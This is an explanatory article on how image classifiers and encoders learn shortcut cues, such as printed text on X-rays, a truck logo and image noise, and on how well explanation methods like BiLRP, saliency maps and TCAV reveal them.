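The first pixels of the two images contribute 2. The other 1 comes from the second pixel of one image and the first pixel of the other, which match because the encoder's first unit adds both pixels. If we compare (2, 1) with itself and add up each row of the resulting table, we get 6 and 4, the same scores that the label-free version of Integrated Gradients gave with a black baseline.

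In a deep network, BiLRP computes an ordinary LRP map of each image for every latent unit. If $r_{im}$ is the score of pixel $i$ for unit $m$ in one image and $r'_{i'm}$ is the corresponding score in the other, the pair's score is

$$R_{ii'} = \sum_m r_{im}\, r'_{i'm}.$$

LRP divides each unit's score among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed, but it can give positive contributions extra weight. Suppose two inputs add 3 and −2 to a unit, for an output of 1. A proportional split gives them shares of 3 and −2. If positive contributions count double, the shares become 6/4 and −2/4, or 1.5 and −0.5. Large scores that nearly cancel would make the map very noisy over many layers. Eberle and colleagues tested the extra weighting on a network they had trained to copy a hand-written similarity rule, so they could work out the right explanation from the rule. Giving positive contributions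 extra weight produced better results.

The pair scores add up to the similarity in ReLU networks without bias terms, which are constants that most networks add to each unit. Two pictures of 224 by 224 pixels have about 2.5 billion pixel pairs, too many to display, so Kauffmann and colleagues sum the scores over patches and draw lines between the patches that contribute most.

### X-rays with printed text

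Kauffmann and colleagues combined two collections of chest X-rays to imitate the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when few scans of COVID patients existed. One collection, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), contained 2,597 scans from before the pandemic. The other, a public collection on GitHub, contained 342 scans with COVID and 193 without. The researchers encoded all the scans with PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on medical images and captions, and trained a linear classifier on the representations.

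When researchers compared pairs of COVID scans, BiLRP traced much of the similarity to text printed on both images, not to the lungs. BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an account of the study from the researchers' institute, reports that PubMedCLIP inherited this reliance on text from CLIP.

A classifier can inherit it in turn. The one that Kauffmann and colleagues trained, a support vector machine, computes its score from the very similarities that BiLRP explains:

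$$s(x) = \sum_n \alpha_n \langle f(x), f(x^n) \rangle + \theta,$$

where training sets the weights $\alpha_n$ and the constant $\theta$. Training scans with COVID have positive weights or none, and scans without COVID have negative weights or none. If a healthy scan resembles the COVID scans only because of its text, that resemblance still raises its COVID score.

The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on scans with and without COVID, was 88.6%. It correctly classified all 45 healthy NIH scans in the test set, but misclassified 10 of the 25 healthy GitHub scans (40%) as COVID. With so few scans, the true error rate on healthy GitHub scans could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%, but the difference between the two sources is still very unlikely to be due to chance.

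This shows that the errors depend on where a scan came from, but it doesn't show that the text is the reason. All 272 training scans with COVID came from GitHub, but only 168 of the 2,720 scans without it did. Anything that distinguishes the two collections, such as the type of X-ray machine or how the hospital processed the image, would help predict COVID. Saliency maps of the classifier also highlighted the printed annotations, but Kauffmann and colleagues don't report blanking out the text or adding it to other scans, which would have directly tested whether the text caused the errors.

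### Logos on trucks and people with fish

They did make such a change for photographs of trucks. They trained linear classifiers on ImageNet pictures to distinguish eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish. The encoders were CLIP, SimCLR, Barlow Twins and a network trained with labels. Barlow Twins is related to SimCLR but uses a different method to prevent all pictures from getting the same representation.

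For a pair of garbage trucks, BiLRP showed that CLIP matched a text logo in the lower left corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched the trucks. For pairs of fish photographs, all three matched the people holding the fish, with CLIP matching their faces in particular. Kauffmann and colleagues then measured accuracy on all the truck pictures with a similar logo added, and on fish pictures with and without people:

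| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks, logo added | Fish | Fish, with people | Fish, without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

The truck result is convincing because the pictures were identical apart from the logo, and only the classifier built on CLIP became clearly worse. In more than half of its errors on these pictures, it labelled another kind of truck as a garbage truck, compared with less than 15% for the other encoders.

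The evidence from the fish is weaker because the researchers selected pictures instead of editing them. They also reweighted the classes, since some kinds of fish appear with people much more often than others. Every encoder scored lower on both the pictures with people and those without than on the full test set, so the reweighting must account for part of the drop. SimCLR did no worse with people than without them, and only Barlow Twins did clearly worse, scoring 75.6% with people and 81.1% without.

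The kinds of error are stronger evidence for the shortcut than the accuracies are. With SimCLR and Barlow Twins, over 70% of the wrong answers on pictures with people were among the six kinds of fish that people most often hold, compared with 55% with the encoder trained on labels. Replacing the person with an empty background would be a more direct test.

Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training methods more than the data. SimCLR and Barlow Twins compare random crops of a picture, and a person in the middle is likely to appear in both crops, whereas a logo in the corner is not. CLIP matches pictures with captions, and text and faces in a picture often help it do so. This explanation is plausible, but CLIP also learned from different pictures, so comparing it with the other two doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

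*From What to How* (2025), a study of CLIP's internal components, found hundreds of unexpected features, including some that respond to text in pictures. It warns that a linear classifier for skin lesions built on CLIP can amplify hidden spurious correlations. Classifying images by comparing them with written class names was more robust to correlations in a particular dataset than training a linear classifier.

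### A defect detector that depended on noise

The next case is a program that looks for manufacturing defects after learning only from pictures of good products. Kauffmann and colleagues call it D2Neighbors. It gives a picture $x$ a high score if it is far from all the training pictures $u_1, \dots, u_N$:

$$o(x) = -\frac{1}{\gamma} \log\left(\frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{-\gamma \|x - u_j\|^2}\right).$$

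Apart from constants, this is the loss of the kernel density estimator with Gaussian kernels. Pictures that score above a threshold count as defective. This simple program averaged an F1 score above 0.9 over five of the 15 MVTec-AD categories (bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood). F1 combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct, and its maximum is 1.

LRP maps mostly marked the defects, but a noticeable part of the score came from the background. To find out why, the researchers rewrote each picture as a sum of waves of different frequencies, which leaves the distances between pictures unchanged. For two pixels, the wave amplitudes are the sum and difference of the pixel values, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$. If a picture differs from a training picture by (3, 1), the squared distance is 9 + 1 = 10. The same distance computed from the waves is 4²/2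 + 2²/2 = 8 + 2, so the difference term, which represents fine detail, contributes a fifth of the squared distance. In the real pictures, much of the unexplained score came from high frequencies, such as wood grain and the bristles of a toothbrush.

The program had received pictures shrunk by keeping some pixels and dropping the rest, which leaves a lot of fine noise. When the researchers instead averaged neighbouring pixels, which gives higher-quality pictures, the share of defects that the program missed rose from 4% to 26%.

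Suppose, for example, that noise adds 6 to every picture's score, a defect adds 3, and the threshold for calling a product defective is 7.5. A good product scores 6 and a defective one 9. If new pictures have less noise, so that it adds only 3, a defective product scores 6 and passes as good. The defect still adds 3, but the threshold was set for noisier pictures.

How a program measures distance affects how much it depends on such noise. Compare a difference of 0.1 at each of 100 background pixels with a difference of 2 at a single defective pixel:

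| Distance | Background | Defect | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute differences | 10 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Sum of squares | 1 | 4 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Sum of fourth powers | 0.01 | 16 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

The average F1 score over the five categories fell least for the distance that gives the background the least weight. The score also fell for PatchCore, a more advanced detector that compares patches using features from a pretrained network, from 0.92 to 0.85. On toothbrushes, PatchCore's score fell from 0.89 to 0.64.

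*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported a similar finding, after comparing maps for several detectors with pixel-by-pixel marks of the true anomalies. Every detector sometimes gave a correct answer for the wrong reason, and combining different detectors reduced the problem.

### Repairing the models

Kauffmann and colleagues tried to repair the encoder and the defect detectors themselves, so that nobody would need to correct every classifier built on them. For CLIP, they removed the feature maps in an early layer that responded most to text. Removing five raised accuracy on trucks with logos from 80.5% to 85.0%, and accuracy on the original pictures was 85.2%. Removing one, two or ten also helped, so the improvement doesn't depend on removing exactly five. But removing 20 left accuracy at 81.2% on both sets, barely better than before the repair on trucks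 with logos and nearly four points worse on the original pictures.

For the defect detectors, they blurred every picture before training and testing. D2Neighbors then had an F1 score of 0.94 with the old resizing method and 0.93 with the new one, and PatchCore had 0.97 and 0.96. This also strengthens the diagnosis, because changing the resizing method hardly mattered once the blur had removed the fine detail.

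Both repairs could hurt performance on other tasks. Recognising shop signs with CLIP requires the features that respond to text, and blurring could hide a hairline crack. The study reports no repair for the X-ray or fish classifiers.

### Planting a cue and hiding it from the user

Nobody had a complete list of the shortcuts in these models, so these cases don't show how often explanations miss one. For *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) therefore planted their own shortcuts. They used hand X-rays labelled by stage of bone development, knee X-rays labelled by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag or vertical stripes to the training pictures of one class, or slightly blurred the background.

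They first confirmed that each model depended on its cue by adding the cue to pictures that the model didn't assign to the marked class and counting how often the answer changed to that class. A model counted as faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time and as sound if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

They then compared saliency maps using the structural similarity index, for which 1 means identical maps. These are the averages for the hand X-rays:

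| Comparison | Tag, plain gradient | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, plain gradient | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model's map and a map of the cue alone | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Faulty and sound models, pictures without the cue | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Faulty and sound models, pictures with the cue | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

A useful method would score high in the top row and low in the other two. The maps marked the tag fairly well when it was in the image, and guided backpropagation did best, even though it had failed the randomisation tests. None of the methods reliably marked the blur.

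The middle row covers the case of an engineer who doesn't know about the cue and has only ordinary pictures. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this engineer to it. The plain gradient's score of 0.37 counts as weak similarity by their rule of thumb, so its maps did differ between the two models. But the engineer has no sound model for comparison, and the maps of two sound models might differ just as much. The researchers could have measured that difference, since they trained five models of each kind.

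False alarms were also a problem. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient's maps for the faulty model had a similarity of 0.71 to a map of the tag alone, compared with 0.76 for a sound model that did not depend on the tag. Someone who saw either model's maps would probably conclude that the model relied on the tag, and would be wrong half the time if the two kinds of model were equally common.

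*TCAV* tests whether a class depends on a concept that the user chooses. The user supplies pictures with and without the concept, and the program finds a direction in one of the network's layers that separates the two sets, then checks whether moving along that direction raises the class score. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist, the scores didn't indicate a problem. Another method looks for concepts automatically by cutting pictures into segments, but it separated the tag from its surroundings in only a quarter of the examples.

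Adebayo and colleagues also ranked training images with influence functions, computed on a simpler model that imitated the network. When a test picture contained the cue, more of the top-ranked training images contained it for the faulty model than for the sound one. A user who happened to choose such a picture could notice this. But because the cue appeared in only one class, more of the faulty model's top-ranked images also came from the correct class, so it looked better than the sound model on the class-match check.

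Finally, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Some knew that the model might rely on a spurious cue and others didn't. The median ratings were as follows:

| Explanation | Sound model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, not warned | Faulty model, warned |
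|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

When people weren't warned, no group clearly rejected the faulty model. SmoothGrad and TCAV still helped a little, since people who saw them rated the faulty model one point lower than the sound one. Ranked training images made people equally cautious about both models, so they didn't help people tell the two apart. Only people who had been warned and saw TCAV scores rated the faulty model below the midpoint.

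### Why shortcut hunts succeed or fail

Lapuschkin and colleagues were looking at pictures that contained the cue, a source tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had one, so ten chosen at random would include at least one tagged photograph 89% of the time. If only 1% had a tag, that chance would be about 10%. Adebayo and colleagues likewise advise using saliency maps on pictures that contain the suspected cue, and using them to explain the class that the cue predicts. SpRAy uses every picture in the collection, so nobody has to pick one that contains the cue.

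A cue is also easier to recognise on a map if it has a definite place in the picture, as tags, logos and people do. The fine noise that the defect detector relied on is more like the planted blur, which has no definite place. Pixel maps showed only that some of the score came from the background, and the researchers had to analyse frequencies instead of pixels to identify the cause.

Not all the discoveries were complete surprises. Kauffmann and colleagues modelled their X-ray experiment on work by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, who had already found that COVID detectors relied on shortcuts. Kauffmann and colleagues also acknowledge that Anders and colleagues had described the garbage-truck logo in classifiers trained with labels. The new finding was that encoders trained without class labels relied on such cues too. In this respect, the researchers were like the people Adebayo and colleagues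 had warned.

Published successes are also a biased sample, because a shortcut that no map reveals doesn't become a case study. The two studies are therefore compatible. Explanations can suggest a visible shortcut to an expert who examines many pictures, but they can't show that a model has none.

In both studies, the decisive evidence came from changing the data. Maps drew attention to the padding, the truck logo and the fine noise, but changing the padding, adding the logo and using a new resizing method showed that the models depended on them. Adebayo and colleagues likewise had to add the tag to new pictures to tell the faulty models from the sound ones, because the maps could mark the tag for both kinds of model.

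### Planted cues in 2025 and 2026

*Feature salience* (2026) gives another reason not to trust a bright spot on a saliency map. In experiments with watermarks and changes in lightness, it found that explanations depend more on how much a feature stands out than on how much it helps with the task. This fits the false alarms on the dog photographs, where the maps highlighted a conspicuous tag even for models that didn't depend on it.

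*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some explanations may help detect unknown spurious cues. It compares explanations from models trained with and without a spurious cue, using a measure that works for any type of explanation. A clear difference would show that the explanations contain useful information. But an engineer who has no sound model for comparison would still have to recognise that information.

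An explanation that covers the training data may reveal a shortcut even when the picture being explained doesn't contain the cue, as with the red square in Bacha and George's sheep experiment. However, the user there already had reason to suspect a problem, because the classifier was mislabelling ordinary sheep.

*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) examines whether a pretrained encoder protects against shortcuts. The experimenters gave each handwritten digit a background texture that matched its class and trained linear classifiers on ten kinds of fixed representation, including DINOv2, a version of CLIP, untrained networks and raw pixels. Average accuracy was 98.7% when the texture matched the digit and 0.5% when it matched another class. The classifiers chose the texture's class in 97.5% of the conflicting cases. Since these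 averages include raw pixels and untrained networks, a shortcut can evidently come from the labelled data without any bias from pretraining.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) varies how reliable the shortcut is. Its pictures show an item of clothing on a photographic background, and the shortcut is a coloured patch, the type of background or a tint over the whole picture. The shortcut matches the item's class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures. One test set keeps the same proportion, and another matches shortcuts to classes at random, which gives 10% with ten classes. A model that used only the 95% shortcut would score about 95% on the first test and 10% on the second. The tint is particularly hard for saliency maps because it affects every pixel and has no location to mark.

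Other methods search for shortcuts by comparing or changing pictures automatically. *SpurLens* (2025), which studies language models that accept images, uses an object detector to rank photographs by how clearly they contain a possible cue. It then compares the model's performance on the 50 highest-ranked and 50 lowest-ranked photographs. Across 20 pairs of objects and cues, the differences in performance had a correlation of 0.99 with those based on human labels. The method can find a cue that matters without a saliency map, but only if the cue is on the list of candidates and the detector can recognise it.

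*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out that saliency maps can miss some shortcuts, such as sensitivity to geometric changes. Its method is to alter a picture until the classifier's answer changes, then check what else has changed. With a blond-hair classifier trained on data with few blond men, altering a picture of a blond woman sometimes produced a picture of a blond man. The hair was still blond, so the classifier must have been using apparent sex as a cue.
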